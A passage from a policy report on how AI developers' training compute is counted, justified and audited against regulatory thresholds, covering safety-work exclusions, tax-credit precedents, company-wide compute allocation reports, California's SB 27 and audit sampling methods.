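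In that case, a shipbuilder claimed the credit for 11 vessels, each the first of its kind for the company. A technician estimated that 87% of the production workers' time on one tanker went into features that differed from an earlier ship. The court ruled that a vessel's newness could not be used to measure how much of the work was experimental. It accepted that designing some parts, such as the tanker's towing bridle, may well have involved experimentation. But the company had claimed whole ships, and its records were not detailed enough to separate those parts, so it received no credit. A developer that claimed its entire post-training stage as safety work would run the same risk.

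Timing was the problem in the U.S. Tax Court case *Gary C. George and Robin A. George v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2026). A poultry company claimed about $63 million of research spending for 2012 to 2014, mostly on chicken feed. In August 2014, when most of that period was over, it hired consultants to look for qualifying research. The consultants finished their written reports in 2017 or later, and the judge asked whether the research or the research credit study had come first.

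The company won where its ordinary business records supported its claims. According to KPMG's *U.S. Tax Court* (2026), the court allowed the claim for a new breed of chicken, whose trial had a clear hypothesis, a control group and detailed analysis. It rejected a claim that the company had tested a new drug dosage, because the company's feed records showed that the dosage never changed. Current Federal Tax Developments' *Which Came First* describes another failed claim, for trials of the best way to give a vaccine. Witnesses couldn't say whether those trials took place in 2012 or 2013, and the credit must be claimed for a specific year.

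The court also rejected an estimate of the company's research spending in earlier years, which reduced the credit rate from 14% to 6%. It imposed no penalties, though, because the company had reasonably relied on its consultants, as Bloomberg Law's *U.S. Tax Court Memorandum Decision Awards Limited Research Tax Credits* (2026) reports. A regulator could likewise reject a badly supported exclusion without fining a developer that had taken competent advice.

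The feed records were convincing because nobody had written them to win a tax case. A developer's job logs have the same advantage if staff label the jobs when they start them. The IRS's *Audit Techniques Guide* (2005) describes a programme that could settle in advance what those labels should cover. Under it, the IRS and a large company agree on the records the company will keep for future research. If the company keeps them, the IRS will generally not reject its claim for lack of evidence, although it can still decide that the work was not research.

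Tax claims are easier to prove in some respects. A taxpayer has to show that an activity such as an experiment took place, which is easier than showing, as a developer must, that no gain in capability occurred. The 80% rule also allows for mixed work, which the word "only" rules out. And a company has to claim a tax credit to get it, so the authority knows there is something to check. A developer whose exclusions take it below the EU threshold doesn't have to notify anyone, so even if it formally carries the burden of proof, its justification may never be reviewed.

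### What a justification would contain

Casper, Bailey and Schreier ask for an explanation, evidence where necessary, and a calculation of the amount, but give no further detail. The table adds detail with a seven-part justification, using red-teaming in the invented project as the example. Its last column shows what they ask for and what is only a suggestion.

| Part | Example: red-teaming the student model | Origin |
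|---|---|---|
| Rule | "Purely diagnostic" processes, EU guidelines | Suggestion |
| Claim | Staff tested the model for dangerous behaviour, and no training job used the results | Casper, Bailey and Schreier |
| Records made at the time | A test plan with a date before the first test; logs that cite the plan | They ask for evidence; the timing comes from tax practice |
| Capability test | File fingerprints show that the tests did not change the model | Suggestion |
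| Where the outputs went | Transcripts in a restricted folder; access logs show no training job opened them | Suggestion |
| Amount | 0.28 million GPU-hours; 0.1 × 10^24 FLOP, ±50% | Casper, Bailey and Schreier |
| Approval | Name, role and date, from someone outside the red team | Suggestion |

The developer should first name the exclusion rule it is relying on, because an activity can qualify under one rule and fail under another. The claim should be specific enough that evidence could disprove it. "Safety testing" is too vague, but a reviewer could disprove "No training job used the results" by finding one that did.

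A plan written before the work began is better evidence of its purpose than an explanation written after the company discovered it was over the threshold. The plan can be short, but it needs to state the risk, the method and what the team expected to do with the results.

The capability test is simple to apply to red-teaming, which leaves the model unchanged. For an activity that trains the model, the developer should save a copy of the model immediately before and after, then give both copies the same capability tests under the same conditions. It should choose the tests, the scoring rules and the largest acceptable gain before seeing any results. Otherwise it could run many benchmarks and pick the few that showed no change.

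Even an honest test can miss a gain. Suppose a model answers 70% of 1,000 questions correctly both before and after the activity. If the two sets of answers are statistically independent, the 95% margin of error on the change is:

1.96 × √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.04

The true change could therefore be as much as 4 percentage points in either direction. Reducing the margin to 1 point would take about 16,000 questions, although comparing the answers question by question usually requires fewer. After allowing for general knowledge, Wang and colleagues found no link between three safety scores and success at customer-service tasks, but they warn that their sample was also too small to rule one out.

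No test can show that the gain was exactly zero, so a regulator would have to decide how large a gain to allow. It would also need to check for refusals, because a model newly trained to refuse dangerous requests may also refuse some test questions, which would lower its score and could hide a real improvement.

The next part, on where the outputs went, should list what the activity produced and which later jobs used it. Transcripts and labelled examples are valuable training material, and another team may find them months after the original work, so the developer should correct the report if the list changes.

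The excluded amount should cover only the work that qualifies. When a whole product fails the test, the tax rules let a court consider a smaller part of it. A developer could likewise exclude one part of a mixed activity if its records separate that part from the rest. As in tax law, the developer could estimate the size of that part, but could not use an estimate to show that it qualified.

Someone outside the team that did the work should approve the exclusion, because they have less reason to defend it. The approver is also someone a reviewer can question. The IRS advises its auditors to interview people with personal knowledge of the research, because they can confirm or contradict the documents.

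### Four cases

Casper, Bailey and Schreier say developers should be able to exclude the filtering of child sexual abuse material from training data. The purpose of this filtering is clear, but developers cannot test its effect by comparing models trained on the data before and after filtering, because that would mean training a second model on illegal material. The justification therefore has to describe how the filter works and how much it removed.

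The compute is usually small. A filtering model with one billion parameters that reads the student's 10 trillion training tokens uses about 2 × 10^22 operations, or 0.3% of the student's pretraining. Excluding this compute becomes doubtful if the same filter also removes spam and badly written text, because cleaner data makes a better model. The developer should count the whole pass unless it can separate the two uses.

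The European Commission has no specific rule for filtering training data. Its guidelines exempt "purely diagnostic processes", such as evaluations and red-teaming, but a filter is not diagnostic, because it changes the training data. However, the listed exemptions are only examples, and the general rule covers compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, so the compute for a filter that removes only abuse material would probably not count.

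The two approaches disagree about refusal training. Casper, Bailey and Schreier would let developers exclude it if it passes their test. Under the Commission's guidelines, it counts because it directly updates the model's parameters. A developer could object that recital 111 of the AI Act refers to activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model", which doesn't describe teaching it to refuse. The guidelines are not binding, so they don't rule out this argument.

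The jailbreak results in *Safetywashing* give the exclusion some support. On all three jailbreak benchmarks, more capable models tended to be slightly easier to trick, so scores for resisting misuse do not seem to simply reflect general ability. However, this is evidence about the benchmarks, and a particular refusal-training run could still improve other skills, for example if the developer adds ordinary questions so that the model does not learn to refuse everything.

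Testing for this can take more compute than the exclusion would remove from the total. In the invented project, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning took 1.0 × 10^24 operations. Suppose refusal examples accounted for 5% of that and were mixed in with the rest of the training data. To isolate their effect, the company would have to repeat the stage without them, using 0.95 × 10^24 operations to justify excluding 0.05 × 10^24. It could instead run the comparison on a smaller model, or train on the refusal examples in a separate step at the end and test the model before and after that step.

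Excluding red-teaming compute is easy to justify unless the developer trains on the results. Suppose the red team produces 10,000 conversations, and the developer later fine-tunes the model on the 500 most successful attacks, with corrected answers. The tests are then no longer purely diagnostic. The Commission counts the compute used to generate discarded synthetic data, so on a literal reading the compute for all 10,000 conversations belongs in the total. The developer could reply that it would have run the tests anyway, but the Commission's rule has no exception for that.

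Under the risk-reduction principle, the developer could still exclude both the tests and the later training if that training only taught the model to refuse. If the corrected answers also taught the model to write better code, the developer could exclude neither, at least for the conversations used in the training.

Training from human feedback has the weakest case for exclusion. People compare pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. They may prefer an answer because it is harmless, but also because it is correct, clear or well written. MT-Bench scores models on how well their answers please people, and its correlation of 78.7% suggests that these scores mostly reflect ability. Ren and colleagues found that some of the best base models, which have no chat training, outscored many chat models on MT-Bench. A developer should therefore count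 this training in full. If it collected separate comparisons for dangerous requests and trained on them in a separate step, that step could qualify for exclusion on the same terms as refusal training.

| Activity | Risk-reduction principle | EU guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering out child abuse material | Out, if separate from quality filtering | Probably out; no specific rule |
| Refusal training | Out, if tests find no meaningful gain in capability | In |
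| Red-teaming, results not used in training | Out | Out |
| Red-teaming, results used in training | Depends on what the training did | In, on a literal reading |
| Training from human feedback | In | In, except for training the reward model |

The EU's test is easier to apply. For most activities, a reviewer needs to know whether the work changed the model's parameters and whether its outputs entered training, and can find out both from logs without judging motives. But a developer near the threshold still has a reason to cut refusal training. That seems acceptable while refusal training is a small share of total compute, but the case for excluding it would be stronger if developers began using much more compute for it.

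### Counting everything instead

Regulators could count all safety work in the total and have developers report it on a separate line. The developer in the first example would report 1.02 × 10^25 operations, including 0.05 × 10^25 for safety. Nobody would have to prove that the work served only safety and did not also improve the model, and a reader could still subtract it. Developers might exaggerate the safety figure to improve their image, which Ren and colleagues list as one cause of safetywashing, but this would not change their legal status.

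However, it restores the original incentive, because the developer could stay below the threshold by cancelling the safety work. Raising the threshold would not help, since a company just below the new threshold would face the same choice.

A small allowance would help more. For example, a regulator could let every developer subtract up to 1% of its total for work on the safety line without proving that the work had no other effect. This would cover five times as much red-teaming as in the invented project. A dishonest developer could gain at most 1%, which is much less than the uncertainty in most estimates of utilisation. The developer at 1.02 × 10^25 would still be above the threshold after subtracting the full 1%, at about 1.01 × 10^25.

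Developers who wanted to subtract more would then need to provide the full justification, but only if the deductions could change their status. A regulator should consider all the deductions together when deciding this. For example, if a developer's total were 1.02 × 10^25, subtracting one safety activity of 0.01 × 10^25 would not bring it below the threshold, but subtracting three would reduce it to 0.99 × 10^25.

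This arrangement works only if the duty to report depends on the total before safety deductions. The developer at 1.02 × 10^25 would notify the regulator, submit its justification for deducting 0.05 × 10^25, and remain subject to the legal duties until the regulator accepted it. The burden of proof would then work as it does in a tax claim, where the company gets nothing until it makes its case. But this would also bring back some of the incentive to cut safety work, because the company would have to comply while it waited. A quick decision would weaken that incentive, and so would an agreement on records before training began, as in the IRS programme.

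## Reports on how a whole company uses its compute

A report on one model leaves out much of what a developer does with its chips. In late 2026 several groups proposed that the largest developers account for all of it in a compute allocation report, which shows how a company divides its computing among uses such as research, safety work and serving customers. The people who have developed the idea furthest want to slow AI development and doubt that monitoring large training runs would be enough.

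### Progress without a large training run

A company can improve its models without starting a training run near a legal compute threshold. Its researchers can use small experiments to find training methods that need less compute, and AI agents can write code and launch experiments for them. Together, such experiments can use far more compute than the final training, as they did for the Moshi speech model.

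Reporting on the whole company also avoids some problems with counting compute by model. All general research goes into one total, so nobody has to decide which model it belongs to, and a teacher model with five students is counted only once. But the report can't show whether a particular model crossed a threshold, so it could not replace the itemised report on that model.

In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) gives another reason to look beyond training runs. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. He argues that if a government delayed large runs but left research alone, researchers would keep finding better methods and the company would store them up, creating what he calls a "software overhang". When the government approved a run, the company could apply all the stored methods at once and capability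 would jump. Before then, the methods might spread to other developers, or China might steal them.

In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed a framework that would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. According to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026), the aim was to give Washington a closer look at this work while a task force under Jay Clayton shaped the government's relationship with developers. Compute figures alone would be a poor measure of this work, because an agent could find a much better training method while using a tiny share of the company's compute.

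### Dean and Larsen's design

Dean and Larsen (2026) published a detailed design in November in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They and Lifland use "pacing" to mean deliberately delaying when AI reaches a given level of ability.

The company first records every workload in a database, with its GPU-hours, the type of chip and the time. The other details it records depend on the kind of work.

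| Workload | Other information in the log |
|---|---|
| Research and development | The job's owner, its code and datasets, the agent that started it, and any jobs or agents it started |
| Serving customers | The customer's account key, the model, the number of tokens, and whether the output feeds into training |
| Internal use of models | An internal key, the model, the number of tokens, whether the output feeds into training, and any research jobs the model launched |
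| Monitoring | The owner, the model, the number of tokens, and the workload it monitors |

The company also keeps transcripts of what its models read and wrote, except where it has agreed not to retain the data. One row in the sample database describes a research job of 96,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips and lists its owner, training script and dataset.

The links between rows are the best part of this design. If an agent launches a training job, the agent's row and the job's row point to each other, so deleting either one leaves the other pointing to a missing row. The entry on whether outputs feed into training would also help when another team trains on red-team transcripts months later, provided that someone updates the entry.

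Next, the company converts its GPU-hours to a common unit, such as H100-equivalent hours. The conversion ratio can change the result substantially. Suppose a company does research on 100,000 H100s and serves customers with 50,000 newer chips, all of them running constantly. If one newer chip counts as two H100s, research takes 50% of the compute. If it counts as three, research takes 40%. Either ratio might be defensible, because a chip's advantage depends on the task, so Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the ratios they use.

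The company then classifies each workload as capabilities or non-capabilities work, using AI for some of the sorting and people for the rest. It also estimates how much of its compute was idle, including spare chips kept to replace faulty ones, downtime, and new equipment not yet in use. Without this estimate, an auditor could not reconcile the logged hours with the number of chips the company has.

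Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with the following split. The numbers are an example and do not describe a real company.

| Use | Share of compute |
|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% |
| Serving customers, output not used for training | 19% |
| Serving customers, output used for training | 2% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% |
| Non-capabilities research and development | 4% |
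| Idle | 7% |

They give the capabilities share elsewhere as 66%, which fits if they add the 2% of customer use that feeds back into training. In a parallel example of a company that has slowed down, capabilities work takes 20% and serving customers takes 51%.

The illustration is close to what company accounts suggest. Epoch AI estimates that research and development took about 60% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025. The equivalent figures from the accounts of MiniMax and Z.ai were 79% and 95%. These are shares of money instead of chip time, and they include safety research, but they suggest that research is usually the largest use of compute.

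The company would regularly publish how it splits its compute, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. Dean and Larsen suggest starting with the safety framework that SB 53 already requires large developers to publish, then moving to a channel with real liability, such as financial disclosures. They expect chief executives and boards would order their own internal checks to make sure they were not signing something false.

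### What counts as capabilities work

Dean and Larsen classify compute as capabilities work if it has "any positive capabilities effects", even if it also makes the model safer. This includes experiments on algorithms, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and any internal use of AI that supports these activities.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* also does not exempt work that makes a model more capable, but it adds a test of the developer's purpose. Dean and Larsen consider only the work's effect. Their approach makes classification easier because nobody has to determine why a team did the work, though small gains in ability are still difficult for a reviewer to detect.

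The rule would make some companies look less interested in safety than they are. All training from human feedback, for example, would count as capabilities work, so a safety team that used most of its chips for this training would contribute almost nothing to the safety share. This is the right way to err if the purpose is to limit progress in capabilities. It works less well if a law also sets a minimum for safety work. A company would then get no credit for a technique that made its products both safer and better, and it might move chips to less useful projects that counted as safety work.

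Dean and Larsen are not entirely consistent about how strict the rule is. Under the main rule, a project with a very small positive effect on a model's abilities is capabilities work. But they also describe non-capabilities research as having "minimal capabilities externalities", meaning very little side effect on ability, and the same project would fit that description. They admit that a precise definition is hard to give, but think the exact line matters little as long as a company can't use its non-capabilities compute for work that greatly improves its models. A company that had to sign the report would probably want a more precise definition.

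Each report would describe a random sample of non-capabilities projects, for example 30, so that outsiders can judge whether the company classified them correctly. Projects that use more compute would be more likely to be selected. Sampling only non-capabilities projects makes sense under a cap, because a company gains by labeling capabilities research as something else and has no reason to label other work as capabilities research.

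The descriptions need to be specific enough for other researchers to object to. "Robustness research" is too vague, but a sentence on what the team trained, on which data, and what it did with the result would be enough. Describing thirty projects every two weeks would produce 780 descriptions a year, presumably many of the same long-running projects. A monthly report, or one that described only projects new to the sample, would probably be almost as informative.

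### How accurate the report could be

A company could evade the system by leaving work out of the log or mislabeling it. Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong motive to cheat. They also warn that the figures could be wrong even if nobody lies, since staff who know which answer their managers want may decide doubtful cases that way.

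They estimate that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even under that pressure. They base this on their own analysis of how companies might cheat and how auditors could respond. The figure is a forecast about a proposed system, not an error rate that auditors have measured in practice.

Whether an error of 6% is acceptable depends on what the report is used for. If it means six percentage points of the company's total compute, and the company reported spending 20% on capabilities work, the true share could be as high as 26%. That is still far below the 66% in the illustration, so an outsider could be confident that the company had made a large cut. But the error is larger than the 4% for non-capabilities research in the illustration, so an outsider could not tell from the report whether that work had doubled or nearly stopped.

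### Whether slowing AI requires these reports

Lifland argues that nearly every plan for slowing AI, short of switching off the chips, needs verified compute allocation reports. He includes plans that seem unrelated to compute, such as requiring a company to install certain safeguards. If the company fails to install them, the government needs some response, and the likely one is to stop or limit the company's work. To enforce any such limit, an auditor has to check that the chips it can see are doing what the company claims, and that the company isn't doing forbidden work on chips it can't see. Both checks are part of verifying a compute allocation report.

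He applies this to a rule that makes a company wait before using a new model in its own research. An auditor would have to check that no internal workload runs the new model, and that the company does not do research with the version it sells to customers and then use the results internally.

The argument is persuasive about the need to account for all the chips, but weaker as a case for the full report. A government that only wanted to approve large training runs would need to know that no unapproved run was under way, but it could establish that without learning how the company divided the rest of its compute between safety research and customers. Lifland partly concedes this, saying that even if such a plan could do without the reports, they would still be needed to slow progress in software. That reason depends on the danger of an overhang, so someone who doubts the danger has less reason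 to want the full breakdown.

Lifland thinks public reports would be ideal but not strictly necessary, since an auditor could verify the figures in private. He rates his overall confidence as medium and says he would not be surprised to have missed something important.

### Capping a share of compute

Once a company can prove how it divides its compute, a government could limit the share that goes to capabilities research. Lifland prefers this to other limits on what goes into research. The company can keep its chips and customers, and the limit takes effect as soon as the company moves chips to other work.

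However, the cap limits only the share of compute that goes to capabilities research, so a company that doubles its compute can double that research without breaking the cap. In the illustration, moving from 66% to 20% cuts capabilities research by a factor of 3.3. If the company's compute grew fourfold a year, as Anthropic's spending on compute has, its research would return to its original level in about ten months. It would still be about ten months behind where it would have been without the cap. That delay could be valuable, but it is a one-off gain unless the government keeps tightening the cap.

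A share cap also favours companies with many customers. Z.ai spent $183 million on computing for research and $9 million on serving customers in the first half of 2025. Assuming that all its research is capabilities work and that spending tracks compute, a 20% cap would allow about $38 million of research if idle chips still counted in the total. If they didn't, it would allow only about $2 million, because research could be no more than a quarter of what the company spent on customers. Anthropic, with its much larger business, could keep $1.4 billion of its $4.1 billion in research spending in 2025. A cap meant to slow the most advanced developers could therefore help them keep their lead over newer ones, unless it exempted smaller companies.

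An alternative is to cap the amount of research compute instead of the percentage. This cap would not loosen as a company grew, and it would allow companies the same amount of research whether or not they had customers. But it would depend even more on the chip-conversion ratios, because an error that affects all of a company's chips equally would distort the amount but cancel out of the percentage.

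### California's SB 27

Senator Josh Becker introduced a bill along these lines, SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, in the California legislature on 7 December 2026. Its sponsors are the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and two advocacy groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project. It is only a proposal. The session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027, according to White in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*.

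SB 27 would require developers to publish monthly reports on how they divide their compute among risk mitigation, research and development, and serving customers. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) correctly describes the reports as subject to independent verification, but Lifland, Halstead and colleagues point out in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026) that the bill would not require verification until October 2028. Their analysis supports the bill, and they have advised the Secure AI Project on it, so their criticisms deserve some weight.

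| Date | What would happen under SB 27 |
|---|---|
| 1 April 2027 | The cap on research compute and the waiting period for new models begin |
| July 2027 | The California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) gains power to set further limits |
| 1 October 2028 | Independent verification of the reports becomes compulsory |

The reports would also cover the abilities of the developer's models and surveys of its employees, including how much AI helps them with their work. This partly makes up for compute figures being a weak guide to how much AI is speeding up research. The compute figures would depend heavily on how the three categories are defined, because the category names do not make clear where to count idle chips or safety research that also makes a model more capable.

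The cap would apply to a "very large frontier developer", which Lifland and colleagues explain is a company that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development, including staff pay, in the past 12 months and has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP. Becker said, without naming them, that the bill would apply to the five labs moving fastest, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). At their 2025 rates of spending, MiniMax and Z.ai would fall well below $1 billion, so they would avoid the problem that a share cap creates for companies with few customers.

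These developers could use no more than a fixed percentage of their compute for frontier research, which includes training, experiments and running AI agents. The bill leaves blank both the percentage and the length of the waiting period, which would start when a developer last changed a model's parameters. Until the period ended, the developer could train and test the model, sell access to it, and use it for safety and security. It could not use the model to automate frontier research, or use the model's output to materially improve its designs or training methods.

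Focal News reports that Cal OES would review both limits every quarter. The office could also require a minimum share of compute for risk mitigation. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, a summary of Becker's announcement, adds that the office would have to make findings and consider less burdensome options before it acted. Quarterly reviews are a sensible way to deal with growth in compute, but the office would have to be willing to make large cuts. If a company's compute grew fourfold a year, a 20% cap would have to fall to about 14% after one quarter just to hold the amount of research steady.

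*RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Roon, a pseudonymous AI commentator, supports other provisions of the bill but worries about using a fraction of compute as one of the measures. Mowshowitz endorses the bill. He says he would not have done so a year earlier because he feared the state would carry it out badly or too aggressively, but he now thinks the risk is worth taking because AI may soon be able to improve itself.

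Lifland and colleagues mainly object that the cap and the waiting period cover only models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. They think training methods are improving so fast that a new model below that line could outperform a larger one from several months earlier, so developers could do much of their research with exempt models. The way compute is counted for a single model therefore still matters under company-wide reporting. For example, the student model in the invented project would be exempt from SB 27's limits if California counted compute as the EU does, but not if it followed the project-wide principles.

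They also worry that start-ups could do research with a large developer's models, outside its cap, and that the developer could then get the results. They think the limits may come too late, too. One member of the group puts the median date for an AI that surpasses human researchers at May 2027, a month after the cap would begin, and the others put it later that year. Those forecasts may well be far too early, and if so, the timetable looks much less alarming.

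The bill also has a weakness in how it measures compute, which is probably easier to fix. It counts operations and lets each developer choose how to measure them, so a developer could pick the method that gives the lowest research share. Even an honest count of operations can mislead. Suppose a company divides its chip time equally between research and customers, but its chips run at 10% utilisation for research, much of which is reinforcement learning, and 30% for customers. Research would account for 50% of the chip time but only 25% of the operations. Dean and Larsen's converted GPU-hours avoid this problem, though someone still has to set the conversion ratios. A single state-wide table of ratios would remove most of the choice.

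The attorney general could seek court orders and fines. For each violation, the fine could be up to $1 million a day or a percentage of the company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater. The bill leaves that percentage blank too. Newsweek describes a draft federal bill, not yet introduced, that would for three years override state laws on the development of AI models.

If California passed SB 27 on its proposed timetable, the cap would operate for 18 months before anyone independent had to check the figures. Lifland and colleagues note that the regulator would have no power to audit them itself during that time. A developer close to the cap would choose its own measurement method and report a result that only its own staff could check. Requiring verification from the start of the cap would help, but the state would have to find enough qualified evaluators by April, and Focal News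 reports that the cost of independent evaluation is still undecided.

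## Auditing the report

An auditor must check whether an accounting report's arithmetic is right, whether the developer classified each activity correctly, and whether anything is missing. The auditor can check most of the arithmetic against job logs and code, but checking the classification requires project records and interviews. Work left out of the report shows up, if at all, in chip inventories, cloud bills and power use. Even if the arithmetic and classification are correct, the report is misleading if it omits a whole training run.

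### Checking what the developer reported

The arithmetic is the easiest part to audit. For the student model in the invented project, the auditor can read the number of parameters from the model's settings file and the number of tokens from the training log, repeat the calculation, and compare the result with an estimate from chip time. The auditor also needs the code, because some errors in a log can't be found from the log alone. When a run crashes, developers restart it from a saved copy of the model, which then processes some of its data again. If the token counter also returns to its saved value, the log omits the repeated work. Whether that work belongs in the total depends on the counting rule, but the auditor should know how much there was.

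Checking classifications takes more judgement. The developer has already given a reason for each exclusion, so the auditor looks for evidence against it. If the developer excluded red-teaming, for example, the auditor searches the access logs for a training job that used the results. Interviews help with what the logs don't cover, such as why a team stopped a training branch. The auditor should ask researchers what they did before showing them the company's justification, since people tend to agree with an explanation their employer has written down.

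An audit can't settle a dispute about the rule itself. An auditor gives an opinion on whether a report follows stated criteria, so when the criteria are vague, two different totals can both pass. Developer A left synthetic data out of its total under California's SB 53 and Developer B included it, but both could get a clean opinion.

### Looking for missing work

An auditor can check an entry by tracing it from the report back to the logs, but this won't reveal work that the developer left out. To find that work, the auditor has to start from a record that the developer did not write for the audit, such as a supplier's delivery notes, and determine how each hour of chip time was used.

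Suppose a company owns 50,000 H100 chips. Over a year they provide 438 million GPU-hours, which the auditor compares with the hours in the job log plus the time the company says the chips were idle or broken. If 2% of the hours are unaccounted for, the chips could have performed about 1.2 × 10^25 operations in that time at 40% utilisation, enough to train a model above the EU threshold. Hiding a run of 10^26 operations, California's threshold, would take about 16% of the year's chip time.

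Dean and Larsen estimate that strong auditing could limit the error in a company-wide report to about 6%. If the same margin applied to missing chip time, an auditor could rule out a hidden run of 10^26 operations at this company but not one of 10^25. At a company with ten times as many chips, the auditor couldn't rule out either run.

The company could claim that the missing hours were idle time, which an auditor can check against its electricity bills. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) note in *Governing Through the Cloud* that a chip draws considerably more power when working than when idle, although power does not rise in proportion to the work done. Suppose each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts when busy, including its share of the servers and cooling, and 0.5 when idle (both numbers are invented). If the company reports 10 million busy GPU-hours as idle, it will use 9 gigawatt-hours more electricity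 than its log implies. That is only about 1.5% of the year's total, and a hot summer might change the electricity used for cooling by as much, so this check can only expose large false claims about idle time.

### How many projects to check

Auditors can't examine every experiment at a company that runs thousands of them, so they take a sample. Dean and Larsen's example of describing 30 projects in each report gives a convenient number to test. Suppose the developer has wrongly excluded some projects, which together make up a share p of the excluded compute. The auditor draws 30 projects at random, giving each a chance in proportion to its compute. A single draw misses the wrongly excluded projects with probability 1 − p, so the chance of drawing at least one of them is:

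1 − (1 − p)^30

| Share of excluded compute misclassified | Chance of drawing at least one such project | Chance of catching one if the auditor recognises half | Draws needed for a 95% chance of drawing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26% | 14% | 299 |
| 5% | 79% | 53% | 59 |
| 10% | 96% | 79% | 29 |

Sampling a misclassified project helps only if the auditor recognises the error. Assuming that the auditor will is the least safe assumption here, because the developer writes the project's description and a model's gains in ability are hard to measure. The third column shows the results if the auditor spots only half of the errors in the sample.

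The formula also assumes that the list of projects is complete, the draws are independent, and the developer finished classifying the projects before anyone drew the sample. A developer who saw the sample first could correct those 30 projects and leave the rest alone.

With a new sample every two weeks, six reports give 180 draws, which raises the chance of drawing a 1% error to 84%. Repetition helps less with misleading descriptions, because a reviewer who accepts one once will probably accept it again.

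Thirty clean draws also don't rule out a large error. If the developer had misclassified 9.5% of the excluded compute, all 30 draws would still be clean one time in 20. In the invented project, the developer excluded 45.4 × 10^24 operations, and 9.5% of that is 4.3 × 10^24. The counted total is 2 × 10^24 below the EU threshold, so a clean sample of this size can't show that the true total is below it.

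The teacher model accounts for 88% of the excluded compute, so about 26 of the 30 draws would land on it. The auditor can do much better with less work by examining the teacher's training directly and sampling only the other 5.4 × 10^24 operations, which consist mostly of smaller runs. To push the company over the threshold, 37% of that remainder would have to be misclassified, and in that case seven draws would have a 96% chance of finding at least one misclassified run. Financial auditors similarly check the largest invoices one by one and sample the rest.

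### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants give assurance at one of two levels. Reasonable assurance is the level used in an annual financial audit. The auditor tests the company's records and internal controls, confirms important figures with outsiders such as banks, then states that the accounts are right in all material respects. The auditor's statement gives a high level of confidence but is not a guarantee.

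Limited assurance takes less work. The accountant mostly asks questions, compares figures and follows up on anything odd, and concludes only that they found nothing to suggest the report is materially wrong. Accountants often review interim financial statements this way, and the EU's sustainability reporting rules require the companies they cover to get limited assurance.

For the invented project, an auditor giving limited assurance would repeat the calculations, compare utilisation with similar runs, and ask who trained the 400-billion-parameter model that generated the synthetic data. These checks would catch slips and careless omissions. They might well miss a run that someone had deliberately hidden, because the auditor would be relying on the company's own logs and answers. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would also test how jobs get into the log, count the chips, obtain bills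 directly from cloud providers, and sample the excluded work.

Both levels depend on materiality, the size of error that would matter to a reader. For a report about a threshold, the obvious measure is the distance to the threshold. The company that counted 8.0 × 10^24 operations would change legal status only if its true total were at least 25% higher, but for a company that counted 9.8 × 10^24, an increase of about 2% would be enough. Even the well-measured pretraining row in the specimen report has a margin of 5%, so an auditor could not give reasonable assurance that the second company is below the threshold. It would be sensible to treat that company as above the threshold, though no current rule requires this.

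Reasonable assurance seems worth its cost for companies a little below a threshold. Limited assurance would usually be enough for a company that accepts it is far above the threshold, since few plausible errors would change its duties.

### Cloud providers as a second source

When a developer rents its chips, the cloud provider has its own records of the work. Heim and colleagues based their account of these records on providers' privacy policies and on conversations with companies of different sizes.

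| Record | Does the provider have it? | Could the customer distort it? |
|---|---|---|
| Type of hardware and hours of use | Yes, for billing | Very difficult or impossible |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Yes, by changing the workload, probably at some cost in speed |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers do | Yes, in the same way |
| Code, data and training settings | No | Does not apply |

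A provider can estimate from billing records how much compute a customer could have used. It can get closer to the real figure with performance counters, which record the instructions a chip has carried out. Both methods give only an upper limit on the compute used for any one model, because they can't show which operations were for that model.

For a small developer, an auditor may need little more than an upper limit on compute, calculated from a few invoices. At the peak speed used earlier, an H100 would take about 2.8 million GPU-hours to perform 10^25 operations, the EU threshold. A developer billed for fewer hours in total cannot have crossed the threshold with its own computing, so the auditor doesn't need to check what the developer left out of its count. Lower-precision arithmetic would roughly halve that number of hours, and the auditor would have to add the compute used to produce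 any data the developer bought or weights it reused.

Billing records also show which customers deserve attention, because very few rent tens of thousands of chips. Heim and colleagues calculate that a run of 10^26 operations would take about 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation. At the peak speed used earlier, about 38,000 would be enough, so a provider that searched only for clusters of 60,000 could miss some runs of this size.

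Providers are less able to tell what the chips were doing. In one line of research, software trained on a public dataset of more than 3,000 jobs correctly identified the type of model an AI job ran 95% of the time. Heim and colleagues warn that researchers in this field mostly ran the jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware, and that a 5% error rate might be too high if each false alarm led to a report to a regulator.

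Even a perfect classifier of this kind would not settle the hardest accounting questions. Generating private synthetic data and answering customers' questions are both inference (running a finished model) and may look the same from outside, but the EU counts only the synthetic data generation. A cloud provider that can't see code or data also can't tell whether a large training run produced a teacher or a discarded version of the student. Cloud records are therefore most useful for finding work missing from a report, and of little use for checking whether work was rightly excluded.

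A developer could also split its work between providers so that each sees only part of it. Heim and colleagues compare this to criminals breaking up a bank transfer to stay below a reporting limit, and suggest that providers share some information to detect it. An auditor can more simply search the developer's payments for providers missing from the report, at least if the developer pays its bills openly. Each provider should then send its records straight to the auditor, as banks do in a financial audit, so that the developer cannot edit them.

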